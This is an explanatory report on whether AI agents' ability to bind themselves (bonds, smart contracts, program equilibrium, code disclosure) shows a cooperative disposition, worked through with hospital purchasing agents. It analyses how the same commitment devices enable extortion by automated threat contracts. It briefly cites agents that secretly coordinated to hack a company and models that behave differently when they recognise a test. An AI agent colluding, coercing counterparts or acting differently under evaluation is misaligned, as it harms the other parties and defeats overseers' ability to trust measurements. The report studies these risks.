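# Does an AI agent's ability to make verifiable commitments show that it is cooperative?

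## What it means for an AI agent to bind itself, and what that could indicate

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts for a person or firm, for example by placing orders, making payments or negotiating. These agents have begun to deal with agents that work for someone else, and often neither side can see how the other makes its decisions. An agent can ease that problem by binding itself, which means removing some of its later options, or attaching a penalty to them, in a way the other side can check. People who study these systems disagree about what this shows about the agent.

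Suppose two purchasing agents work for different hospitals, and each has collected supplier quotes that the other would like to see. They will swap lists once, at the same moment, and never deal again. Sending an honest list puts the sender at a disadvantage, because the cheapest suppliers have limited stock and the other hospital may buy it first. A doctored list sends the other hospital to the expensive suppliers and leaves the cheap stock available. Before the swap, one agent offers to place $3,000 with an escrow service and lose the money if any quote on its list turns out to be false.

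The other agent now has good reason to expect an honest list. But the offer may not show that the agent making it is cooperative, meaning that it would have sent an honest list even with no money at stake. Perhaps only a cooperative agent would make the offer. Perhaps any agent with a wallet would, and it could use the same wallet to back a threat. Or perhaps it no longer matters whether the agent is cooperative once the money is in place.

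### The game the two agents are playing

Game theorists call this situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs in thousands of dollars saved, and the first agent's payoff written first, it looks like this:

| | Second agent honest | Second agent cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First agent cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first agent saves more by cheating, whatever the second does. It saves 5 instead of 3 if the second is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the second cheats. The same is true for the second agent. So two agents that care only about their own savings both cheat and save 1 each, although they could have saved 3 each by being honest.

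With a bond of 3, the first agent gets 5 − 3 = 2 from cheating an honest partner and 1 − 3 = −2 from cheating a cheat, while honesty still brings it 3 and 0. Honesty is therefore the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any bond above 2. But the bond doesn't change the second agent's incentives. That agent can still cheat, collect 5 and leave its bonded partner with nothing, so a careful agent would offer its bond only if the other posts one too. With both bonds in place, honesty is each agent's best choice and each saves 3. This result doesn't depend on either agent's character, so a purely selfish agent could sign the deal and would then keep it.

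The conditional offer is a promise, in which the agent commits itself to benefit the other, or not to harm it, if the other complies. A threat commits the agent to harm the other if it refuses. For instance, one hospital's agent might announce that it will outbid the other on every order, at a loss, unless it receives the other's list. The political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that a promise costs its maker money when it works, because the maker then has to deliver, while a threat costs its maker money when it fails. In both cases the maker will be tempted to back out when it has to pay. This is why it would want a device that holds it to its word, and a device that does this for promises can do it for threats as well.

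### Four ways to bind an agent

The idea of binding oneself is much older than AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) described bargaining tactics that rest on voluntarily and permanently giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer wants a house worth $20,000 for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the bet. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. This works only if the seller can see the bet and the buyer cannot undo it. It also needs a legal system that enforces bets, so people's ability to bind themselves depends partly on where they live and which institutions they can use.

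For AI agents, four devices matter most here.

The hospital agent's bond is the simplest. The agent can still take any action, but some actions would lose it money. The counterpart can check that the money is there, who holds it, and what would trigger its loss, but must also consider whether the holder might let the agent off. Schelling noticed this weakness in his own example, where the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A bond therefore binds the agent only to the extent that its holder refuses to renegotiate. Somebody must also decide whether a breach has occurred, which is easy for a late payment and harder for a misleading list of quotes.

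A smart contract replaces the holder with a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out agreed transfers when its conditions are met. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic case. One agent writes and deploys a contract that will pay another under stated conditions, and the second agent verifies it on the blockchain. The payer can then no longer withhold the money once the conditions are met. However, the contract can respond only to facts that reach it through a reliable digital channel. The paper illustrates this limit with an agreement about a building's appearance. The hospitals have the same problem, since no blockchain records what a supplier quoted over the phone.

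With an escrowed policy, the agent or its owner lodges a fixed decision rule, or a particular version of a model, with a third party that runs it or certifies that it is the one running. The agent gives up the chance to reconsider. Schelling's human equivalent is a purchasing agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The counterpart can check that the rule in use is the one in escrow, for example by remote attestation, a technique that lets an outsider verify which software a machine is running. It then knows that the rule will not change, but may still have little idea what the rule will do, particularly if the rule is a language model whose behaviour nobody can work out from its parameters. Chan and colleagues observe that if a commitment works by altering the agent so that it will take a certain action, the user can still escape by switching the agent off.

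Code disclosure goes further by showing the counterpart the program that will choose the agent's actions. The counterpart can read the program, run it on test cases, or have its own program read the code and respond to it. Game theorists study this last possibility as program equilibrium. Disclosure alone doesn't remove any of the agent's options, because the agent could show one program and run another. It becomes a commitment when something ties the disclosed program to the one actually running, which attestation can also do.

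Real designs combine these devices. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a contract in which a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The family's side puts €300 in escrow. The money goes to the agency once its agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, and back to the family if the consulate refuses the visa or thirty days run out. Before signing, both parties verify the software that holds the money and fix the model and prompt that will be used to judge whether a hotel is good enough. This prevents the family from withholding payment for finished work and the agency from collecting for unfinished work. Both still have to trust the proof checker, the software around it and the description of what each tool does in the world.

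### Being able to bind, choosing to bind, and being cooperative

The hospital agent's offer shows most directly that the agent can place a bond. This report calls that ability commitment capacity, meaning what an agent can bind itself to, given its skills and the devices available to it. An agent may lack this capacity because it cannot work out which bond would reassure the other side, or because its owner never gave it a wallet. Only the first reason concerns the agent's own abilities.

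Willingness to bind is how often, and under what conditions, an agent binds itself when it could decline. The offer is one data point about that willingness. A well-meaning agent might refuse because it distrusts the escrow service or expects a dispute over what counts as a false quote, while an unscrupulous one might accept every bond that earns it more than it costs.

A cooperative disposition is a stable tendency to seek mutual benefit and not to exploit others, even when exploiting them would benefit the agent and nothing prevents it. For the hospitals, the test is what the agent sends when there is no bond. A cooperative agent can still refuse to deal with a known cheat, or insist on a bond from it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*. An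 agent that cooperates in every Prisoner's Dilemma, whoever it faces, gets 0 each time the other player cheats, and few firms would deploy it.

The same document distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. The ability to make commitments is a capability. Willingness to make them and a disposition to cooperate are both propensities, but for different behaviour. People easily mistake one for the other because an agent that offers to bind itself so often goes on to behave well under the commitment. The Foundation's companion text, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, warns that many capabilities useful for cooperation also have harmful uses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about credible commitment specifically.

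### What it takes to measure a disposition

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, give the distinction a more exact form. They treat capabilities and propensities alike as dispositions, properties that concern what a system would do under conditions that may never arise. A wine glass is fragile while it stands untouched on the shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Formally, the object to be measured is a function,

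p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v, given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. For a capability, the relevant features are demands, such as the number of steps in a sum. For a propensity they are incentives: what the system stands to gain, who is asking, whether anyone seems to be watching.

Measuring such a function takes four steps. The investigator specifies the system under study, proposes which features of the situation drive its behaviour, defines a scale for those features before testing, and then varies them while holding the system fixed. Voudouris and colleagues present this as a framework for a science that does not yet exist and illustrate it with toy cases, so it is a standard to aim for, with no track record yet. For the hospital agents, an investigator would run the swap many times, raise the reward for cheating from 5 to 10 to 50, remove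 the signs of monitoring, take the bond away and put it back, and record how often the list is honest. The resulting curve would describe the agent's cooperative disposition. A second curve, showing how often the agent offers a bond as bonds become more expensive or less necessary, would describe its willingness to bind itself. Self-binding would then indicate cooperativeness to the extent that the second curve predicts the first.

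An agent's keeping a binding commitment is weak evidence of how it would act without one, because we observe it only where cheating would not benefit it. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass inside a protective box. The glass is still fragile, and an investigator should know whether the measurement is of the glass alone or of the glass and box together. In the travel contract session that Ciliberto and colleagues script, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the software blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. The family ends up in a hotel that meets the contract's standard, but without the software the agent would have booked the one that paid the commission.

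### Why people look for structural evidence

Dispositions are laborious to measure, so a shortcut is attractive. One is to use a structural indicator, which is evidence about an agent drawn from how it is built or what it can do rather than from its record of cooperative choices. The hospital agents have no record with each other. A reputation system could supply one, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with outsiders, notes that reputation depends on persistent identity, because an agent with a bad history can otherwise return under a new name. A stranger can check whether an agent has access to an escrow account or a smart contract before their first deal. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates for agents could list such tools, and that if counterparties preferred certified agents, developers would have a reason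 to build agents with cooperative features.

They also report that TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices, often carried out no checks. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A badge that is easy to get appeals most to those who need help appearing trustworthy. A bond, unlike a badge, puts money at risk, but how much this helps depends on whether it costs untrustworthy agents more than trustworthy ones.

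The other obvious way to gather evidence is to have the agent play Prisoner's Dilemmas and count how often it cooperates. Cecilia Elena Tilli, in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that such counts are weak evidence of how agents behave in real deployments. The games are too simple to generalise from, and when researchers make them more complex, it becomes hard to separate cooperativeness from reasoning ability. Language models are also highly sensitive to framing, so the same payoffs in a different story can produce different play. The classic games probably appear in the training data, so a model may have learned the expected answer. Some models may cooperate only because they are too poor at strategy to work out what they would gain by defecting, and this kind of cooperation should not reassure us. A model may also behave differently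 when it recognises a test, which is a serious problem if the test looks nothing like the agent's normal work.

Some of these complaints hold up better than others. The models Tilli considered could fairly be called strategically incompetent, and she expected that to change. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, which makes it harder to attribute an agent's good behaviour to an inability to scheme. But agents that are better at strategy are, if anything, more likely to notice that they are being tested. Researchers also still build tests from small games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) derives a set of canonical structures from the two-player, two-action games and maps AI risks onto them. This covers a wider range of situations, but it does not by itself address framing or test awareness.

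Tilli proposes instead to break cooperative behaviour down into constituent properties and study those. Researchers would establish how a given property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how much of it an agent has. They could then test each property with many different tasks, some of them hard to recognise as tests. She would still use simulated games to check whether agents with certain properties reach the predicted outcomes. She concedes that the method could go wrong if researchers neglect or misdefine a key property. The abstract of her later workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents. Willingness to bind may well be one of these, since an agent might offer bonds to strong counterparts but not to weak ones.

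Her list has five clusters, and the one on communication and commitments has separate entries for credibility, trustworthiness and coerciveness. Self-binding falls under credibility, which covers whether the agent can communicate believably, for instance by sending costly signals or removing its own options. Trustworthiness is about keeping commitments even when this puts the agent at a disadvantage, and not making commitments it may be unable to keep. Coerciveness is the effective use of threats. The wording is still inconsistent about whether these are abilities or tendencies. In the Foundation's version, the question is whether the agent *can* communicate credibly or coerce, while in the version posted to a web forum, it is whether the agent *can and does*. The difference matters for the hospital agent, which could be able to bind itself but not do so.

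Whether a property on the list is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is deployed, so Tilli does not claim that any of them is desirable in itself. Credibility benefits everyone who deals with an agent that keeps its word and rarely threatens, but it makes a coercive agent's threats work. The list also does not imply that the three properties go together. An agent could score high on credibility and low on trustworthiness by binding itself whenever a deal requires it and cheating whenever it is not bound.

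## The view that self-binding shows a cooperative disposition

Suppose the hospital agent that offered the $3,000 bond never meant to send a doctored list. The bond then removes only an option that the agent would not have used, so the agent loses nothing apart from the trouble of arranging it. An agent that hoped to cheat gives up the gain it wanted, because cheating an honest partner now brings it 2 instead of 5. So anyone who sees an agent offer a bond that it could have declined has some reason to think that the agent was going to be honest anyway. The argument holds even if some exploiters bind themselves, as long as they are more reluctant to do so than honest agents are.

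The view becomes stronger as the commitment covers more of what the agent does. A bond on one list discourages only one lie. At the limit, an agent would show every counterpart the complete rule by which it makes decisions and be unable to replace that rule afterwards. Its commitment and its disposition would then be the same thing, since the rule produces everything it does. If the rule never allows exploitation, the agent will never exploit anyone.

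This argument is more about an agent's willingness to bind itself than its ability to do so. The ability alone would be evidence of cooperativeness only if owners who plan to exploit others tended to leave it out of their agents. That is unlikely, because the wallet that provides the ability is also useful for ordinary payments.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from an idea that John von Neumann introduced in the 1940s, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file other programs can read. Tennenholtz imagined players who each submit a program to a computer, which runs all of them. Each program can read the others before it chooses an action. Suppose the two hospitals submit identical programs that send an honest list if the other program's text matches their own, and a doctored list otherwise.

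Each program compares the two files, finds that they match and sends an honest list, so each hospital saves 3. Because the programs only compare text and don't have to run or predict each other, they can't end up waiting for each other forever.

If the second hospital submits any other program while the first keeps its own, the first hospital's program finds a mismatch and cheats.

| Second hospital submits | First program | Second program | Second hospital saves |
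| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same matching program | honest | honest | 3 |
| A program that always cheats | cheats | cheats | 1 |
| A program that is always honest | cheats | honest | 0 |
| The matching program with a comment added | cheats | cheats | 1 |

In the ordinary game, cheating is attractive because it brings 5 against an honest partner. Here the first program is honest only towards its own copy, so a hospital that switches can never collect the 5. It can get at most 1, instead of the 3 it had before. The same holds for the first hospital. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz's proof is the same argument with letters instead of numbers. The program is older than the proof, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

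The result shows that honesty can be stable, but not that it will happen. Two programs that always cheat also form a program equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game can likewise be sustained as a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz shows that programs can sustain many other outcomes too, including some that favor one player over the other.

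The last row of the table shows why exact matching is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Two hospitals with equally honest agents from different suppliers would cheat each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, liken a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. A list of acceptable programs would help only with those that somebody thought of in advance. Exact matching is also a problem for anyone who wants to infer a disposition from the program, because a program that cooperates with its copies and cheats everyone else is not cooperative in any broad sense.

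Proof-based programs check what the other program will do instead of how its text reads. FairBot, described by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", the theorem says that it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. The system can prove from their code that if S is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, making S true. By the theorem, S is therefore provable, so they do cooperate. This works even if the programs are worded differently or written in different programming languages. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*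 (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) proves the same result for programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what these programs would do, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

Simulation also avoids the need for exact matching. The program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, usually simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. With a small probability it cooperates without simulating, which stops two such programs from simulating each other endlessly.

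### Dispositions that others can partly see

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits it most at each moment, so it breaks an agreement whenever breaking it is more beneficial. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people it expects to keep theirs, even if it could gain by breaking them. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument that people should become constrained maximisers because the disposition brings the highest utility anyone can in practice attain in dealings with people who share it. People offer a constrained maximiser agreements that they wouldn't offer a known cheat.

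This works only if other people can tell who is who. Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. His argument has a simple mathematical form, which carries over to the hospital payoffs. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them takes a straightforward maximiser for a fellow cooperator and loses out. Whenever cooperation and exploitation both fail to occur, each side gets 1. The average payoffs are then

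constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

and the constrained maximiser does better when

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as being fooled. If only a tenth are, it has to be more than 6.5 times as likely. So the disposition is advantageous only where people are fairly good at spotting it, and they have to be better at spotting it when it is rare.

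Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objected that we would do better still if we only appeared trustworthy, gained admission to agreements and then broke our promises whenever we could expect to benefit. Gauthier answered that people are too translucent to keep this up. In the formula, Parfit's cheat can raise q, and Gauthier's answer is that few people can raise it far enough. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the model but still found it inadequate. He thought the argument might apply only to a single rational actor who enters a population of people who follow fixed rules, whereas Gauthier needed it to work when everyone is choosing a disposition.

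The economist Robert Frank proposed a mechanism that could make such deceit difficult. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he argued that emotions commit people to acts that go against their immediate interests. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating tends not to cheat, even if nobody would find out, and someone with a temper will take revenge even when it leaves them worse off. These emotions help a person only if others can detect them beforehand. Frank thought others often can, because most people find it hard to produce a blush or a convincing facial expression at will.

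He did not expect cheats to die out, because checking people takes effort. His reasoning also works with the hospital payoffs. Suppose an agent can give up 0.6 of its payoff to find out reliably whether a partner is honest. An honest agent that checks, and then deals only with honest partners, ends up with 2.4. If it doesn't check, it gets on average 3 times the share of honest agents in the population, which is more than 2.4 once that share passes 80%. Above 80%, honest agents stop checking, and cheats do better than honest agents. Below 80%, honest agents check, the cheats can deal only with each other for 1 each, and honesty spreads, so the population settles around 80% honest.

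An AI agent's friendly wording can't fill the role that the blush has in this account, because a developer can train a model to write warmly and also to cheat. Code that a counterpart can inspect, with attestation that it is the code now running, comes closer to what Frank had in mind.

The philosopher Peter Danielson (1988) wrote the disposition as code in *The Visible Hand of Morality*, a review of Gauthier's book. His rule, which he calls selfsame cooperation, is in something close to the programming language Prolog. Al cooperates with anyone who is committed to selfsame cooperation with Al. If Betty follows the same rule, each commitment refers to the other, which looks circular. Danielson solves this by having Al's program check whether Betty's program contains the conditional clause, without working out whether the clause's condition is true. Like the matching program, Al's program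 treats the other player's rule as text. Tennenholtz cites Howard and Danielson as earlier writers on such conditional moves and presents program equilibrium as a rigorous way to implement them.

Danielson favoured another rule, reciprocal cooperation, under which an agent cooperates only with players whose own cooperation depends on the agent's. He admitted in the review that nobody had yet tested his claim for this rule against the "unexpected deviousness" of a tournament. An agent following the rule also cheats anyone who cooperates unconditionally, and he defended this at length in *Artificial Morality* (1992).

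All three writers need little further argument to get from commitment to disposition, because the other party sees the same thing that will produce the agent's conduct, whether that is a settled character, a tendency to feel guilt, or a decision rule.

### What spreads when players can commit

Evolutionary models add a reason to expect such dispositions to be common. In these models, players tend to copy strategies that do well, so successful strategies spread. *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han et al., 2012) models players who can propose a commitment before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. They play a single round, so they have no future dealings to protect. Arranging a commitment has a cost, and a player who breaks it pays a penalty. Cooperation emerged when the penalty was large enough compared with that cost.

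Strategies that spread under these conditions need not reflect a cooperative disposition. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han et al., 2013) presents a later model that includes free-riders, who never propose a commitment. They cooperate if another player arranges one and cheat if nobody does. Suppose arranging a deal in the hospital game reduces the proposer's payoff by 0.5, and two proposers who meet split the reduction equally. Each of them then gets 2.75. A free-rider who meets a proposer gets 3 and leaves the proposer with 2.5, while two free-riders who meet get 1 each. The two strategies do equally well when about 86% of players are proposers, so neither drives out the other. The remaining players, about one in seven, would accept and keep every commitment offered to them, and cheat whenever there was none. The proposers always play under a commitment, so their success isn't evidence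 of how they would act without one.

Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* (2021), come closer to Frank. They argue that researchers should look less at the Prisoner's Dilemma and more at games in which one player moves after the other. In a trust game, the first player decides whether to hand over something valuable, and the second then decides whether to give back a share of the gains. A second player who cares only about its own payoff gives back nothing, so the first player hands over nothing. But if the first player can see that the second is committed to giving back a share, the first has reason to trust the second, and both do better. Selection can favour this commitment even if the players never meet again and cooperators are no more likely than anyone else to meet each other. On their account, commitment helps explain honesty and sincerity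 in people. It also helps explain anger and vengefulness, because someone known to reject insulting offers, even at a loss, tends to receive better ones.

The models' results depend on the commitment being visible, which is a matter of degree. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased the amount that emerged under replicator dynamics, a standard evolutionary model in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

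### How much of the agent the commitment covers

Frank holds the view most fully. He thinks that visible signs of commitment are evidence that a person will refrain from cheating even when cheating would benefit them. Akdeniz and van Veelen defend his account as an explanation of human morality. Gauthier and Danielson hold the view for agents whose dispositions or decision rules others can see. The rest supply premises for it. Tennenholtz, Barasz and colleagues, Critch and colleagues, and Han and co-authors show that commitments can make cooperation stable or help it to spread, but they do not conclude that an agent able to commit has a good character. None of these writers argues that an AI agent is cooperative because it has access to an escrow account.

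The hospital agent's bond covers one list on one day. Even a purely selfish agent would post it if its partner refused to deal otherwise, and would then cheat the next hospital that didn't ask for one. A constrained maximiser would treat the first hospital the same way. The argument that exploiters avoid binding themselves therefore assumes that they can find victims who will deal with them without a bond.

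According to Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Gauthier's rule requires people to keep mutually beneficial agreements in Prisoner's Dilemmas and to maximise their individual utility in every other situation. An agent that followed it would be a reliable partner in a deal, but might take whatever it could from someone with whom it had no agreement. Gauthier's later theory goes further. According to a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it holds that rational interaction aims at Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

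A commitment that covers an agent's whole decision rule does reveal its disposition, but that disposition may be exploitative. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot to FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, cannot be exploited by any opponent, and defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally. They defend this with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold could be described as playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks the person should repay the virus by infecting friends. This defense is reasonable for viruses, but if the unconditional cooperator is another hospital's naive purchasing agent, PrudentBot cheats it because it gains by doing so and nothing prevents it. An agent with a cooperative disposition would not do this.

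Even a well-meant rule can be hard to judge from its code. Critch and colleagues compare a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect with one that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The first looks nicer, and they prove that it never exploits anyone. But when each program can search through long enough proofs, two copies of the first defect against each other, while two copies of the second cooperate. The reason is again Löb's theorem, which makes the expectation of defection self-fulfilling, just as it does the expectation of cooperation.

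A selfish owner in Tennenholtz's game also has good reason to submit the matching program if the other owner does, because no alternative would earn it more. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this line of work to players with private information, and it too starts from the question of how far rational, self-interested agents can cooperate. A counterpart that reads the program learns how it will act in this game, but learns little about how the owner's next agent will behave if the owner can submit a different program tomorrow. In the hospitals' case, inferring disposition directly from commitment would require a policy that governs every swap, including those where the partner asks for no bond, and that the owner can't quietly replace.

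## The view that it is a neutral ability which serves threats equally well

Suppose that a week after the swap, the hospital agent that posted the $3,000 bond wants another hospital's list and has nothing to offer for it. It can lock the same $3,000 in a contract that will spend the money outbidding the other hospital for scarce stock unless the list arrives by noon. For both the swap and the threat, the agent has to work out what the other side cares about, write conditions that a program can check, and show that it can't take the money back. Someone who knows only that the agent can do these things can't tell whether it will use them to trade or to extort.

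Suppose half of all agents are cooperative, half are exploiters, and 80% of each group can post a bond. An observer who learns that an agent can post one should still think it 50% likely to be cooperative. If exploiters sought out this ability more eagerly, so that 90% of them had it, the estimate would fall to about 47%.

Schelling studied promises and threats together, and the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) compared them in *Credible Commitments*. In his account, both rest mainly on specialised investments that are hard to reverse, but firms make credible commitments to support an alliance or exchange, and credible threats to get ahead of a rival.

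Writers on AI have adopted this position. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study of software that acts for its users, argues that commitment is neither good nor bad in itself. It predicts an arms race among assistants, because those that can commit more credibly will tend to get their way, possibly at other people's expense. In *Cooperative AI*, a personal post, a staff member at the Cooperative AI Foundation recalls reading the agenda that set out the field, which lists understanding, communication and commitment among the elements of cooperative intelligence. The writer first thought the list sounded dangerous, because deception, manipulation and extortion need the same abilities, and still thinks so.

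### A threat in numbers

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have a payoff of 1. A can harm B, but doing so also hurts A, leaving A with 0 and B with −3. A demands a payment of 2 and announces that it will harm B if B refuses.

| What happens | A ends with | B ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B pays | 3 | −1 |
| B refuses and A does nothing | 1 | 1 |
| B refuses and A harms B | 0 | −3 |

If A has not bound itself, B can ignore the demand. Once B has refused, A would give up 1 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so a selfish A does nothing and both keep 1.

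Now suppose that A first deploys a contract that will automatically harm B unless B pays. B can choose only between −1 and −3, so it pays. A ends with 3 and loses nothing by binding itself, because the contract never has to carry out the harm. This illustrates Slantchev's contrast between threats and promises, since A would take a loss only if the threat failed.

A could have demanded more, because B prefers paying to being harmed as long as the demand is below 4. A also doesn't need to be certain that B will give in. If B pays with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from making the threat and 1 from leaving B alone, so the threat is worth making whenever *p* is above one third.

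The example also shows how a coercive agent could build a good record. A did exactly what it had committed to do and harmed nobody. If its threats always worked, a reputation system that counted broken commitments and acts of harm would give A a perfect score.

### How lopsided a deal can be

Conditional commitments can also produce very unequal deals without any threat. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and colleagues, 2010) considers two-player games in which each player can choose a commitment that depends on the other's, or play without one. It proves that every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs can be reached in an equilibrium of a single commitment game of this kind.

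A payoff pair is feasible if the players could reach it by some joint choice of actions, which may involve chance. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the other did its worst. For B, this floor is

v(B) = the minimum, over A's strategies, of the most that B can get in reply.

In the hospitals' Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst the first hospital can do to the second is cheat. The second hospital's best reply is to cheat as well, which brings it 1, so the floor is 1 for each of them. The fair deal, in which each saves 3, is well above this floor, but so are many other deals.

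One of them uses programs that read each other. The first hospital's program cheats with probability 0.6 against a program that is certain to be honest with it, and always cheats against any other program. The second hospital's program is honest with the first hospital's program and cheats against any other. Tennenholtz's text matching is enough to implement this. Both hospitals submit the same file, which contains separate instructions for each hospital and tells both to cheat if the files differ.

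The second hospital saves 3 when the first is honest and 0 when it cheats, so on average it saves 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The first saves 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Neither gains by switching:

- If the second hospital submits anything else, the first one's program cheats. The second can then save at most 1, which is less than 1.2.
- If the first hospital submits anything else, perhaps a program that always cheats, the second one's program cheats too. The first can then save at most 1, which is much less than 4.2.

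The second condition explains why the second hospital's program can't be honest with everyone. If it were, the first hospital would switch to cheating all the time and save 5.

The first hospital could cheat slightly more often, up to two thirds of the time, because the deal holds as long as the second hospital saves at least 1. Together the hospitals save 5.4 under the lopsided deal, compared with 6 under the fair one, but the first hospital has no reason to care about the total.

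This is a hard bargain and not a threat. Without a deal, both hospitals would cheat and save 1 each, so even the second hospital gains 0.2 from the deal. In the earlier example, B ended up with −1, although it would have kept 1 if A had left it alone. The theorem covers both cases because a player's floor depends on the worst that the other player *can* do, and not on what the player would get if the two never interacted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both amounts are 1. In the threat example, B's floor is −1, because once A has bound itself to punish refusal, the best B can get is −1, by paying. The extorted outcome therefore still counts as individually rational.

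The programs that produce the fair deal and the lopsided one differ only in the probability of cheating a partner that is certain to be honest, so both take the same ability to write.

### Why a threat needs a promise as well

B had a reason to pay only because it assumed that A would not harm it after being paid. Suppose B thinks A will harm it with probability *r* even if it pays. The harm reduces B's payoff by 4, so B's average payoff is −1 − 4*r* if it pays, compared with −3 if it refuses. B should pay only if *r* is below one half.

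Repeated demands cause a similar problem. If A can extract another 2, B will have given in twice and end up with −3, the same as if it had refused at the start. If B expects a third demand, it should refuse the first. A therefore benefits from being able to commit to making no further demands.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that coercion needs a credible assurance as well as a credible threat, because a target that expects punishment either way has no reason to comply. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims have more reason to pay if the attacker can guarantee that they will get the files back.

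An assurance of this kind is a promise in the ordinary sense. A commits itself not to harm B if B complies, and could back this with a bond that it would lose by making a second demand. B would welcome the bond, since B has already decided that paying is better than being harmed. An observer who sees only the bond would see an agent risking its own money to guarantee good behaviour, just as the hospital agent did. So it isn't safe to treat promises as the cooperative use of binding and threats as the coercive one. To classify a promise, the observer needs to know why the other side needed it.

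### Games in which players can deploy contracts

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) presents a general model of games in which players can deploy smart contracts before play starts. The game is a tree, and each branching point belongs to the player who moves there. A contract cuts some of its owner's later moves from the tree, but must always leave at least one. Choosing a contract is a move in a larger game, which analysts can solve by working backwards from the end.

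In the threat example, A's only decision comes after B has refused, when A can harm B or do nothing. A therefore has three possible contracts: one removes nothing, one removes the option to harm, and one removes the option to do nothing. Under the first two, B refuses and A keeps 1. Under the third, B pays and A gets 3, so A deploys it. The contract works by committing A to harm B after a refusal, even though doing so would be irrational at that point.

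Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. A game with one contract gives the same result as the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model, in which a dominant firm commits to a strategy before its competitor chooses. With two contracts, the leader's contract can also depend on the follower's. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that the leader can then punish the follower for choosing the wrong strategy, which makes the leader stronger still.

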